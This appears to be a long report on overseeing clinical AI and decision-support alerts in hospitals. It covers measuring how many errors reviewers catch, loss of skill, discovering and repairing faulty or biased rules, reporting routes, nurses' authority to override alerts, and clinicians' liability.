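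### Fewer errors and weaker review

If rare errors do make reviewers less vigilant, a better tool won't make patients safer by as much as its accuracy suggests. The number of errors that get past review is

number of drafts × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital replaces a tool that makes errors in 5% of drafts with one that makes errors in 2%. Reviewers come to trust the new tool and catch fewer of its errors.

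| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts with an error | 50 | 20 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 4 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 16 |

The new tool makes 60% fewer errors, but only 20% fewer reach patients. If the reviewers had stayed as careful as before, only 8 errors would have reached patients. A smaller improvement could even do harm. With errors in 3% of drafts and the same drop in detection, 24 errors would reach patients, more than with the old tool.

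Review also takes much longer for each error caught. At one minute per draft, reading 1,000 drafts takes almost 17 hours, which works out to 33 minutes per error caught with the old tool and more than four hours with the new one. The hospital might reasonably drop the full reading and keep only a checklist of drugs, doses and sides of the body.

A hospital can't tell from a dashboard that counts edits whether the tool is making fewer errors or reviewers are missing more of them. Suppose the number of corrected errors falls from 30 to 4 per 1,000 drafts. The tool may have improved, as in the table. Or it may still make 50 errors per 1,000 drafts, of which reviewers now catch only 8%, so 46 get through.

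One way to tell them apart is to plant errors. The hospital adds drafts with known mistakes to the ordinary queue and counts how many its clinicians correct. The software has to stop these drafts from reaching a patient or the record, even if a clinician approves them. The mistakes should resemble the ones the tool makes, including omissions.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how often clinicians catch them. If they catch 12 of 20, the detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus ten percentage points takes more than 90 planted errors, which a hospital could spread over several departments and months.

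Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, because they would meet mistakes more often. None of the experiments described here tested that. They used planted errors to measure detection over a single session, so they don't show whether a regular programme would improve it. Measuring detection is still worthwhile, because a hospital that doesn't is relying on a safeguard of unknown strength and, as Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop*, leaving clinicians responsible for errors they can't reliably detect.

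### Losing the skill to review

Clinicians who always work with AI may get worse at working without it. That would weaken the hospital's backup procedure for when the tool is off. It might also weaken review, because a radiologist must be able to find a pneumothorax to notice that the software missed one.

Sánchez's search found only one study with direct evidence of this. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for routine use. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of about a fifth. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

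The fall may have a cause other than lost skill, though. Sánchez objects that the study wasn't randomised, so a seasonal change, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The mix of patients seems the most serious of these. Once AI was available, some patients still had a colonoscopy without it, and if those patients tended to be at lower risk, endoscopists would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill hadn't changed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

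Three months is also too short to show that a loss lasts. The endoscopists may have kept their skill but become less attentive, perhaps from waiting for a marker that never appeared on the screen. In that case, a few weeks of regular practice without AI might restore their performance, whereas retraining would take longer if they had lost the ability to recognise small adenomas.

Even if the loss is real, AI could still raise detection overall. In the Polish study, the detection rate fell by 6 points in procedures without AI, while in the two trials it rose by about 9 and 14 points in procedures with AI. If all these figures held in one hospital, endoscopists would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in more than roughly 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Patients examined without it would still be worse off than before. A hospital that can't offer AI in every room should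 therefore track the detection rate in the rooms that lack it and give its endoscopists regular sessions with the software switched off.

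## Finding, reporting and correcting a harmful rule

When a clinician corrects a drafted note or overrides an alert, she protects one patient. If the rule is at fault, similar patients face the same danger, and their clinicians may not notice it. To prevent that, someone has to report the problem, someone has to work out what is wrong with the rule, and someone with the authority to change it has to do so.

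### Six faults that need different repairs

A nurse who reports that "the alert is dangerous" could be describing any of six faults.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken logic | A reminder stops appearing because a drug's code has changed | Correct the code and test the rule |
| Bad threshold | A sepsis alert goes off so often that nurses stop responding promptly | Choose a new threshold from local results |
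| Outdated clinical premise | A reminder recommends a treatment that guidelines have dropped | Rewrite or retire the rule |
| Missing exclusion | A warning about tablets also appears for eye drops | Add the exclusion and check that it isn't too broad |
| Biased proxy | A model predicts cost, and staff read the result as illness | Change what the model predicts, usually with the vendor |
| Sound alert, unsafe action | An accurate sepsis alert leads to a large infusion for a dialysis patient | Keep the alert and change the response |

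*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a real case in which a warning about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm also appeared for antibiotic eye drops, which don't carry the same risk as antibiotics that circulate through the body. In another case, an organisation had set its duplicate-drug alert to ignore drugs given by different routes. That is sensible for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet, but it also silenced the alert for patients who were getting one blood thinner by mouth and another by injection.

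The first step in telling a design error from a build error is to compare what the rule does with its written design. If the two differ, an analyst can usually correct the rule without reopening the clinical question, but if they match, the clinicians who approved the design have to review it again. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports 68 faults in alerts from 14 US sites. Eleven came from a wrong design and 14 from building a sound design incorrectly, such as by entering 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a chlamydia screening reminder.

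Changing a harmful rule in the wrong way can leave the harm in place. Suppose a sepsis alert triggers an infusion when a patient's predicted risk reaches 15%, and a dialysis patient with a 40% risk nearly dies from the excess fluid. If the hospital raises the threshold to 30%, the next patient like her will still get the infusion, while patients with healthy kidneys and a 20% risk will no longer trigger the alert.

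### How hospitals discover broken alerts

Some faults go unnoticed for years. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. One was in a reminder to order yearly thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often affects the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code and still got reminders, so the number of reminders fell only gradually. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the reminder and it didn't appear. By then, about 9,800 reminders were missing.

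The team then graphed all 201 active alerts in the system and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left them blank, which prevented it from firing. The researchers estimate that about 177,000 reminders were missing, though these were for far fewer children, because one child can generate several reminders.

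The other two faults produced too many alerts, so staff noticed them almost at once. After a software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. Later, a service that classified drugs failed, and for 19 days the system recommended aspirin or similar drugs for heart patients who were already taking one.

The 2018 study found the same difference between unwanted alerts and missing ones.

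| How someone discovered the fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
| Someone reviewed how often alerts fired | 17 |
| Someone read the reasons for overrides | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Other | 4 |

Users reported more than half of the faults, but they were much more likely to notice an unwanted alert than a missing one. At one hospital, a link to an outside service that checked orders for scans failed for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring detected the failure because alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to none. This is a strong argument for scheduled monitoring, since users can't report a missing alert if they don't know to expect it.

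The users' share also depends on how Wright and colleagues found their cases. Most came from interviews and surveys, where staff could describe only faults they already knew about.

Neither study shows how many patients these faults injured. The 2018 researchers considered sorting cases by clinical impact but had too little information. They also defined a malfunction as an alert that doesn't work as designed or expected. A protocol that works as designed but gives dialysis patients too much fluid might therefore never have entered their collection.

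The Brigham researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and unrepresentative. The more useful finding was that users at Brigham itself often knew about the faults, but the people responsible for patient safety and software, who could have corrected them, mostly didn't.

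### Reading what clinicians type

Hospitals can look for that knowledge in the comments doctors enter when they override an alert. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* explains that the five faults in the table above were found by chance when a student researcher was reading overrides. In one case, doctors kept dismissing a recommendation to give insulin, leaving comments such as "Patient already received insulin". They were right, because an error in the rule made it miss some earlier doses.

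Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, turned this accident into a method by examining every rule in their database that had at least ten override comments. They classed 62 of the 120 rules as broken, 13 as working but open to improvement, and 45 as fine, according to *Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a summary of the study by the software company Extract Systems. The 75 rules that needed attention made up 26.6% of all the rules in the system. Aaron and colleagues call their count a lower bound, which makes sense because the sample would have missed broken rules with few comments.

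The researchers also compared ways of deciding which rules to check first. A simple program that learned to classify doctors' comments put the most broken rules near the top. Checking the comments against a list of irritable words also did well and took less work. Ranking rules by their number of comments, regardless of content, did worse than putting them in random order.

This method depends on meaningful comments. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found free text in fewer than one in 200 overrides, and about two-thirds of that text was nonsense such as "CCCC". The most common choice from the menu of reasons was "physician approved override", which gives an investigator no useful information. A comment box is probably useful only where staff have seen that somebody reads the comments. Partners HealthCare,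 the hospital group where Aaron's team worked, began reading its comments every day.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) asked clinicians to review its alerts. Its Clickbusters programme awarded volunteers points and prizes based on their overall impact on the system. VUMC (2022) reports that some alerts were removed, some changed and others left alone because they already worked well. Programme sponsors or the relevant clinical committees decided on the recommended changes. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteers reviewed 84 alerts in two rounds and that the weekly number of alerts fell by more than 70,000, or 15.43%, which implies a drop from roughly 450,000 to 380,000.

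Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but the figure doesn't show whether patients became safer. If a prize depends on how many clicks a volunteer saves, finding an annoying alert that fires 5,000 times a week improves the volunteer's chances more than finding one that fires ten times and injures someone. A hospital that copies the programme could give extra points for finding a dangerous rule, however rarely it fires.

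### What an override rate can miss

Hospitals often judge alerts by the share that doctors override, because the software counts overrides automatically. In this illustration, two alerts each recommend halving the dose of a blood thinner when a patient's latest kidney result is low.

| In one month | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Times fired | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overrides | 1,920 | 1,920 |
| Override rate | 96% | 96% |
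| Sampled overrides that proved right | 95% | 95% |
| Alerts followed | 80 | 80 |
| Patients harmed because a doctor followed the alert | 0 | 6 |

Doctors handled the 1,920 overrides well, usually because they knew that the patient's kidneys had recovered since the test. But six of the 80 patients whose doctors followed Alert B developed a clot on the lower dose, a harm rate of 7.5%. Anyone who looks only at overrides will miss these clots and conclude that both alerts are just a nuisance.

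Reading the charts of all 80 patients whose alerts were followed would take about 13 hours at ten minutes each, and would find every injury that the charts record. Reading more overrides wouldn't help, because none of the six injured patients is among them. A random sample of 100 from all 2,000 alerts would include about four followed alerts and would miss all six injuries nearly three times out of four.

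Those charts would also help the hospital choose a fix. Deleting the alert would prevent the six injuries, but some of the other 74 patients may have needed the lower dose. If all six patients' kidneys were recovering, the hospital could instead require a second recent result before the alert fires.

An override doesn't always mean that the doctor rejected the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor said that she would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of these doctors were checking something before they acted on the advice.

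A high override rate or a sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to investigate a rule. A low rate is weak evidence that the rule is safe, since doctors may be following bad advice.

### A premise in plain sight and a hidden proxy

Two of the best-known harmful rules in American medicine came to light by quite different routes.

Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. For years, the standard US equations also raised the estimate if the patient was Black. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied it by 1.159 because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, better measured kidney function than other participants with the same creatinine level. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 21. US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney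 transplant at 20 or below, so she would have had to wait until her kidneys got worse to start.

The race term was visible without a data audit because many laboratory reports printed a separate result for African American patients. Medical students and doctors objected that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's biology, and some hospitals dropped the term on their own. In 2021 a task force from the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation fitted without race. The national transplant network later required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and get their lost waiting time restored.

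The new equation tends to underestimate kidney function somewhat in Black patients and overestimate it in others. A lower estimate can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug. The task force also urged wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, which makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

The algorithm that used healthcare costs as a measure of need was much harder for a clinician to question. It helped health systems choose patients for a programme of extra care, and a doctor who saw one patient's score could not tell that scores were systematically too low for Black patients. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published an analysis in *Science* that compared the scores with patients' actual health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because the health system had spent less on them at the same level of illness.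 The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in its own national data. Together they tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Changing the threshold would not have achieved this, because the fault was in what the algorithm predicted.

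Clinicians could challenge the kidney equation because they could read it. For a commercial model, a committee has to ask the vendor exactly what the model predicts, then compare the model's scores with patients' health in each group.

### From the first report to the repair

Most harmful rules are more local than these, and a hospital can deal with them in days. Suppose a nurse finds that a sepsis alert has prepared an order for a large infusion, and that a dialysis patient is struggling to breathe. The hospital should respond roughly as follows.

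1. The nurse makes the patient safe. She stops the infusion and calls a doctor, whether or not she is sure that the rule is at fault.
2. She reports the event and mentions the alert.
3. An analyst preserves the output and the version of the software that produced it.
4. Analysts search for other patients whom the rule may have harmed.
5. A clinical reviewer grades the severity.
6. Someone with the authority to do so suspends or restricts the rule.
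7. The clinical owner and the analysts find the cause.
8. They correct the rule, or the committee withdraws it.
9. A different analyst and a clinician retest it.
10. The clinical owner tells the nurse what the hospital found and changed.

The order of steps should change when the danger is immediate. If another dialysis patient could get the same infusion tonight, suspending the rule should come straight after making the first patient safe.

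It is easy to forget to save the evidence, which can be hard to recover later. When the Brigham team investigated the missing lead reminders, the database in which staff were supposed to record every edit showed no change to that rule since 2006, and the automatic log was also faulty. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule was at the time. An analyst should therefore save the score, the readings used to produce it and their times, the wording on the screen, and the versions of the rule and the model. This is even more important for a language model, which may produce a different answer if run again.

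How analysts search for affected patients has to depend on how the rule failed. If it gave bad advice, they look for patients whose clinicians followed it. After the false aspirin recommendations, they would look for patients who ended up on two similar drugs. If an alert failed to appear, they look for patients it should have appeared for, such as people on amiodarone with no recent thyroid test, some of whom may still need the test.

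The reviewer should rate severity by the harm the rule could have caused, as well as the harm it did cause. If a nurse stops a potentially fatal infusion in time, the event is a near miss, but the next patient is in just as much danger. The reviewer should also consider how many patients the rule affects and whether it is still running.

*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) recommends regular audits that can lead a hospital to retrain a tool or stop using it. If a hospital can't get the vendor to change a biased model, it may have to stop using the model.

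Retesting has to cover more than the corrected rule. In one of the 68 cases, an analyst changed a shared definition of coronary artery disease to fix one alert and broke another that used the same definition. Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system, retesting existing rules after any change, and having someone other than the analyst who built the rule do the testing. For the sepsis alert, the test cases should include the patient who was hurt, other dialysis patients, and septic patients with healthy kidneys who should still get prompt treatment.

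The last step is to tell the nurse who reported the rule what the hospital decided. This takes five minutes and is probably the easiest step to skip. A nurse who hears nothing may reasonably conclude that reporting is a waste of time, and one who fears punishment may not report at all. If the hospital keeps the rule, it should explain why to the nurse who reported it, because she may know something the investigators missed.

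### Stopping a rule at three in the morning

Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to have plans for pausing a tool in an emergency and to make clear who has the authority to decide. Each hospital has to fill in the names. The example statement for a sepsis alert gave the power of suspension to the clinical owner, who is normally asleep at three in the morning. One workable arrangement is this:

| Person | What they may do |
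|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Decline to follow the rule for her own patient |
| Charge nurse or senior doctor on the ward | Tell staff there to wait for a doctor before taking the action that the rule requires |
| Senior clinician on call for the hospital | Suspend the rule everywhere; the IT analyst on call switches it off |
| Clinical owner, by the next morning | Keep the rule off, restrict it, or propose restoring it |
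| AI governance committee | Approve the return of a suspended high-risk rule |

One senior clinician can suspend the rule, but restarting it takes more people. That seems right when a mistaken suspension means a night of extra work and a mistaken restart could kill someone. It would be wrong if the hospital had no safe way to work without the rule.

For that reason, the senior clinician should stop only what is necessary to remove the danger. In the nurse's case, the clinician can switch off the prepared fluid order but keep the alert, so that septic patients still get a prompt assessment. If the score itself is faulty, the whole alert has to stop, and nurses go back to the paper sepsis checklist. If a dosing alert is faulty, a pharmacist might check every order for the drug concerned instead.

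When an alert has stopped firing, the hospital has to start the manual checks at once, because patients have already been without the alert for some time and switching it off would achieve nothing.

### Duke Health's reporting system

The procedure depends on the first report reaching people who understand the tool. Duke Health added an AI flag to the form its staff already use to report patient-safety events, so they don't have to learn a second system. Joyce and colleagues say these reports typically come from the tool's users or from staff who deal with patients' complaints.

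When someone flags an event, a central monitor from the governance team investigates it with the clinical reviewer and the tool's clinical and model owners. The clinical reviewer records what happened, how serious it was, its root cause, the remedy, and the potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

Duke also keeps a central store for concerns that fall short of a safety event, such as that a tool is hard to use, seems unfair or doesn't fit how a ward works. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* quotes a clinician at Brigham who said of its sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it". *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to identify patients with suicidal thoughts. It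 relied on diagnoses in the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission, and gave the nurse no action to take. Complaints like these would belong in Duke's store. Neither describes an injury, but ten similar ones about the same tool would be a good reason to open an investigation.

Dashboards show Duke's leaders how many issues and safety events each tool has produced, by severity and location. The counts are adjusted for how often staff use each tool, because five events in 1,000 uses are more worrying than ten in 100,000. Joyce and colleagues describe the system's design but don't report how many AI-related events it catches.

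### Why AI's part may go unrecorded

The flag works only if the person filing the report knows that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues note that clinicians may not realise that a tool is part of their work, and that patients and their families, who often notice harm first, usually can't see it. Staff may also attribute the event to something else. AHRQ advises hospitals to train risk managers to recognise that AI can both contribute to a harm and hide its source.

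Suppose the nurse writes only, "Dialysis patient given two litres of fluid, now short of breath". The hospital files the report as a medication error and retrains whoever started the infusion. Because the report doesn't mention the alert, nobody corrects the rule behind it.

An AI flag can also miss harmful rules. The sepsis score may have been correct, and the order may have come from a protocol that someone wrote by hand, so a careful nurse could truthfully answer that AI was not at fault. A better question for the form would be, "Did an alert, score, draft or automatic order influence what happened?" The software could also attach a list of the patient's alerts and AI outputs from the previous day, so that investigators could look for the rule's influence even if nobody had mentioned it.

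### Reports outside the hospital

Other hospitals may be running the same rule, and they won't hear about the fault from an internal form.

Hospitals should usually report a harmful rule to the vendor first, because the vendor can correct the software and warn its other customers. Joyce and colleagues recommend agreeing on a route for safety reports that includes the tool's clinical champion and lets the hospital and the vendor investigate together. Telling the vendor is worthwhile even when the hospital's own threshold caused the problem, since other hospitals may have chosen the same one.

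A patient safety organisation collects confidential reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns. In their 2025 guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI suggest sending it details that don't identify the patient. If three hospitals each have one dialysis patient injured after a sepsis alert, the organisation can notice the similarity between injuries that each hospital may see as an isolated accident. The guidance also mentions a registry for health AI that CHAI was planning.

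FDA rules apply when the tool is a regulated medical device, and the FDA considers a sepsis alarm to be one. Federal rules require a hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer, within ten working days, about any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The hospital must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These requirements also cover errors in how staff used the device, so a hospital may have to file a report even if the score was accurate. Reporting less serious problems to the FDA is voluntary.

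All these routes depend on somebody noticing a problem. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that instead automatically collects and compares results from certain AI tools at participating organisations. This could reveal, before any radiologist complains, that a tool has begun to miss cases. But it wouldn't detect a dangerous protocol at one hospital if the tool's outputs there were correct. To detect that, the hospital still needs someone like the nurse who stopped the infusion, and a report that mentions the alert.

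## Who may say no, and who answers for harm

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who found the BioButton's alerts vague, once got an alert that one of her cancer patients had sepsis. She was sure that it was wrong and that the algorithm hadn't allowed for his leukaemia, which disturbs the white cell count many sepsis tools use. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol after such an alert unless a doctor approved an override, and she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a risk of infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

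UC Davis described its rules differently. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, which relays a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, the hospital said it recommended but did not require drawing blood after a sepsis alert. It said a nurse who felt strongly that this made no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the doctor, and would face discipline only for something "blatantly against standards of care".

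In both accounts the nurse phones a doctor, but in one she is asking for permission and in the other for advice. The difference matters most when the doctor doesn't answer. A nurse who needs permission has to draw the blood, while one who needs only advice can hold off and keep watching her patient. A hospital should put in writing whether its nurses need permission or only advice.

Beebe had a weaker objection than Hart, who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient. A blood test does little harm, but a missed infection can quickly kill someone with leukaemia. The negative result doesn't show that the test was a mistake, because nobody could have been certain of it beforehand. Beebe's better complaint was that she had to act on the alert without being able to find out why it had appeared.

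### Permission on paper and in practice

Clinicians need more than a policy that lets them override any AI output. In a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande and two colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Knowledge is often missing. In Nurse.org's survey, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 60% of nurses with some exposure to AI at work said their employer hadn't trained them adequately.

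Authority depends on rank as well as policy. Hart was arguing with the charge nurse, and Scientific American says his objection came across, at least in the moment, as defiance. He was experienced and prepared to refuse, but a nurse in her first month might well have started the infusion. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. If he is right, newer nurses are the least likely to see a reason to object, and they also have the least standing to do so.

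Time can matter more than either. Suppose obeying a sepsis alert takes a five-minute blood draw, while overriding it takes 15 minutes of finding a doctor, explaining the problem and writing a note. A nurse who doubts six alerts in a shift would need an extra hour to override them all. She will probably draw the blood instead, and the hospital will record that as agreement with the tool.

Fear of discipline also pushes a nurse to follow alerts. Suppose she is 90% sure that an alert is false. An unnecessary blood test does 1 unit of harm, and delaying treatment for real sepsis until she rechecks the patient does 5. Following the alert then does 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units of harm on average, and holding off does 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so holding off is better for the patient. But nobody disciplines a nurse for an unnecessary blood test, and she could lose her job for missing a case of sepsis. If she is thinking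 about her own position, she'll follow the alert even when she is almost certain that it's false.

A hospital that punishes only mistaken overrides will therefore discourage good ones too. Becker's Hospital Review reports that clinicians expect nurses to rely more on AI if hospitals penalise them for overriding it.

### What surveys of nurses show

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed 1,042 nurses and found that AI had prompted 24% of them to make choices about patient care and staffing that they believed "were not in the best interest of patients". Of that 24%, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they couldn't, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The Journal reported the results in the same June 2023 article.

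The 31% who couldn't override AI are a share of the 24% who reported a bad prompt. That 24% is about 250 nurses, so roughly 78, or 7% of everyone surveyed, reported both a bad prompt and no power to override it. Another 85 or so had to ask first. The question also covered both patient care and staffing. Being unable to change a calculation of how many staff a ward needs is a real grievance, but a different one from having to give an unsafe infusion.

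The union has an interest in the survey's results. Its executive director asked Congress, in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Castillo, 2023), to give clinicians a legal right to override AI and a right to bargain over whether employers introduce it. Nurses who are unhappy with AI are also more likely to answer a union's questions about it. The survey is therefore good evidence that some nurses feel unable to refuse, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many do.

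A newer survey by National Nurses United, from January to March 2024, drew more than 2,300 responses. Where hospitals used scores to predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they couldn't modify a score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images or sounds to produce results such as pain scores and wound assessments, 29% said they couldn't change them.

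Those figures don't show that the nurses had to act on the scores. A hospital has a good reason to stop staff from editing the scores, because it needs the originals to check the tool. But a nurse needs somewhere to record her own assessment beside the score, and the freedom to act on that assessment. A wound assessment that nobody can correct is more worrying, because the next nurse may rely on it as a description of the wound.

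Independent surveys are smaller and cover other topics. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. Of these, 26.8% tended to trust AI too much, 41% had balanced trust, and 32.2% resisted it. The resistant group had the strongest intention to override alerts and the lowest psychological safety, meaning the belief that they could question decisions or admit mistakes without suffering for it.

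A nurse who is afraid to argue with a colleague can still dismiss a message on a screen, and then nobody else learns that she disagreed. If this happens, a high override rate could be a sign that staff don't feel able to object openly. The survey can't establish this. It measured what nurses said they would do in written scenarios, only 47 of them had formal training on the tools, and it was done at a single time, so it can't separate cause from effect.

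### Settling a disagreement at the bedside

The Nevada dispute ended well partly because a doctor happened to overhear it and helped. A hospital can make such help dependable with a short procedure for any dispute over an output or a rule. The times here are examples.

1. **Pause the disputed action, and nothing else.** If the argument is about a large infusion, the nurse still takes vital signs, draws blood and prepares the antibiotics.
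2. **Call a named senior clinician.** The rota gives a name and a number for every shift, with a second name if the first person doesn't answer within five minutes. It shouldn't be the person who gave the disputed order.
3. **Decide at the bedside.** Each side states the fact it is relying on. The senior clinician examines the patient, asks her what she wants if she can answer, and decides.
4. **Record the decision.** Two lines are enough to give the output or rule, the objection, the decision and who made it. The record is the same length whichever side wins, so that neither choice costs more paperwork.
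5. **Review it within a week.** The tool's clinical owner reads every dispute and looks for repeats. Three objections about dialysis patients should prompt an investigation of the rule.

The pause suits actions that can wait, such as a routine scan or a transfer planned for the afternoon. An emergency is harder because doing nothing is also a decision. Hart's patient had dangerously low blood pressure and couldn't have waited half an hour for a discussion. The senior clinician then has to come at once or decide by phone, while staff go ahead with everything nobody disputes.

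When no senior clinician answers, a reasonable default is to take the option that is easier to undo, provided the patient can safely wait for a decision. By that standard, Beebe should have drawn the blood, because untreated sepsis may do more lasting harm than a needle mark. Hart should have withheld the large infusion and kept calling for help. A small hospital with one doctor on duty at night might name an experienced nurse from its rapid response team as the second contact.

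A nurse who still disagrees with the decision should be able to decline to carry it out herself if she believes it is dangerous. The senior clinician then takes over the task and the responsibility for it. This should be rare, and if it happens every week, the hospital has a problem that a disagreement procedure won't solve.

"Without blame" can't mean that every override is acceptable. A nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert without looking at the patient has been careless, even if the alert was false. UC Davis's exception for conduct blatantly against standards of care is fair in principle, but it gives a nurse little idea of which overrides could lead to discipline. It would be clearer to promise that nobody will be disciplined for an override, even a mistaken one, if they examined the patient, gave a reason and called for help.

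### Committee seats and bargaining

Other people choose the tool and write the protocol before a nurse can object at the bedside. The National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI refers to clinicians and the workforce but doesn't explicitly mention nurses. Cary, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, want hospitals to put nursing leaders on governance committees by name, give them protected time for the work, and let them see a model's inputs and outputs. They also want a charter that defines who can make which decisions.

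Decision rights are easy to overlook. A nurse on the committee might be able to vote, delay a launch until ward staff have tried the tool, or only comment. If she can only comment, and the meetings fall during her shifts, she has very little influence despite being a member. Cary and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have measured how much nurses' involvement improves a tool, so the case for involving them rests mainly on what they know about the work.

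Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that hospitals should ask nurses first and believe the nurse if she and a doctor disagree. He came to this view after the chief nursing officer objected that his team had doctors but no nurses. His advice is good on whether staff can answer an alert during a medication round, but it goes too far as a general rule. At Mount Sinai, where any employee can propose a tool, a wound-care nurse suggested one that predicts bedsores. Robbie Freeman, the chief digital transformation officer, says its use is high partly because she trained other nurses.

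Nurses' unease about a patient can also influence a tool directly, bringing attention to the patient before there is any alert to dispute. Researchers at Columbia University built a warning system called Concern, which tracks how often nurses check a patient and whether they write notes such as "seems off". Brigham and Women's Hospital has used it. In initial results reported by Becker's Hospital Review, Concern warned of deterioration five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods.

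A hospital can usually take back a committee seat, whereas a union contract is enforceable. Beebe, a union representative at UC Davis, had a contract that let her request a formal discussion before the BioButton arrived. She and other nurses asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. She says leaders had few clear answers and treated the questions as resistance to technology. The hospital went ahead with the pilot, which the contract gave her no power to veto.

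Castillo wants a stronger right. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would require hospitals to bargain over any use of AI as a condition of taking part. This would give nurses real influence in hospitals that ignore them. But unions also bargain to protect jobs and staffing, and those aims can conflict with patients' interests when a tool is safe and saves nursing time. Bargaining seems best suited to workload, training and discipline, including the promise about honest overrides. A committee that includes nurses should decide whether a tool is accurate enough for dialysis patients, and its decision shouldn't depend on what else is in that year's contract.

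### Liability for following an output and for overriding one

Clinicians can get into legal trouble whether they accept an AI output or override it. Toro-Tobon's article in *The BMJ* opens with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst. The AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have a needless and possibly harmful biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and if the AI was right, she may be liable for delaying cancer treatment.

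Hashimoto and colleagues explain that malpractice depends on whether the clinician departed from the care a reasonably competent colleague would have given in similar circumstances, and whether that harmed the patient, so a decision that turned out to be wrong is not enough by itself.

| | The output was wrong | The output was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician followed it** | Liable if a competent colleague would have noticed the error | Little risk |
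| **Clinician overrode it** | Little risk, unless the care she gave instead was careless | Liable if a competent colleague would have acted on it |

Few courts have yet ruled on medical AI. In older cases, courts held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, and noted that a doctor must verify critical information independently. Pointing to the computer's recommendation is therefore unlikely to be much of a defence for a clinician who gave two litres of fluid to a patient with a visible dialysis catheter.

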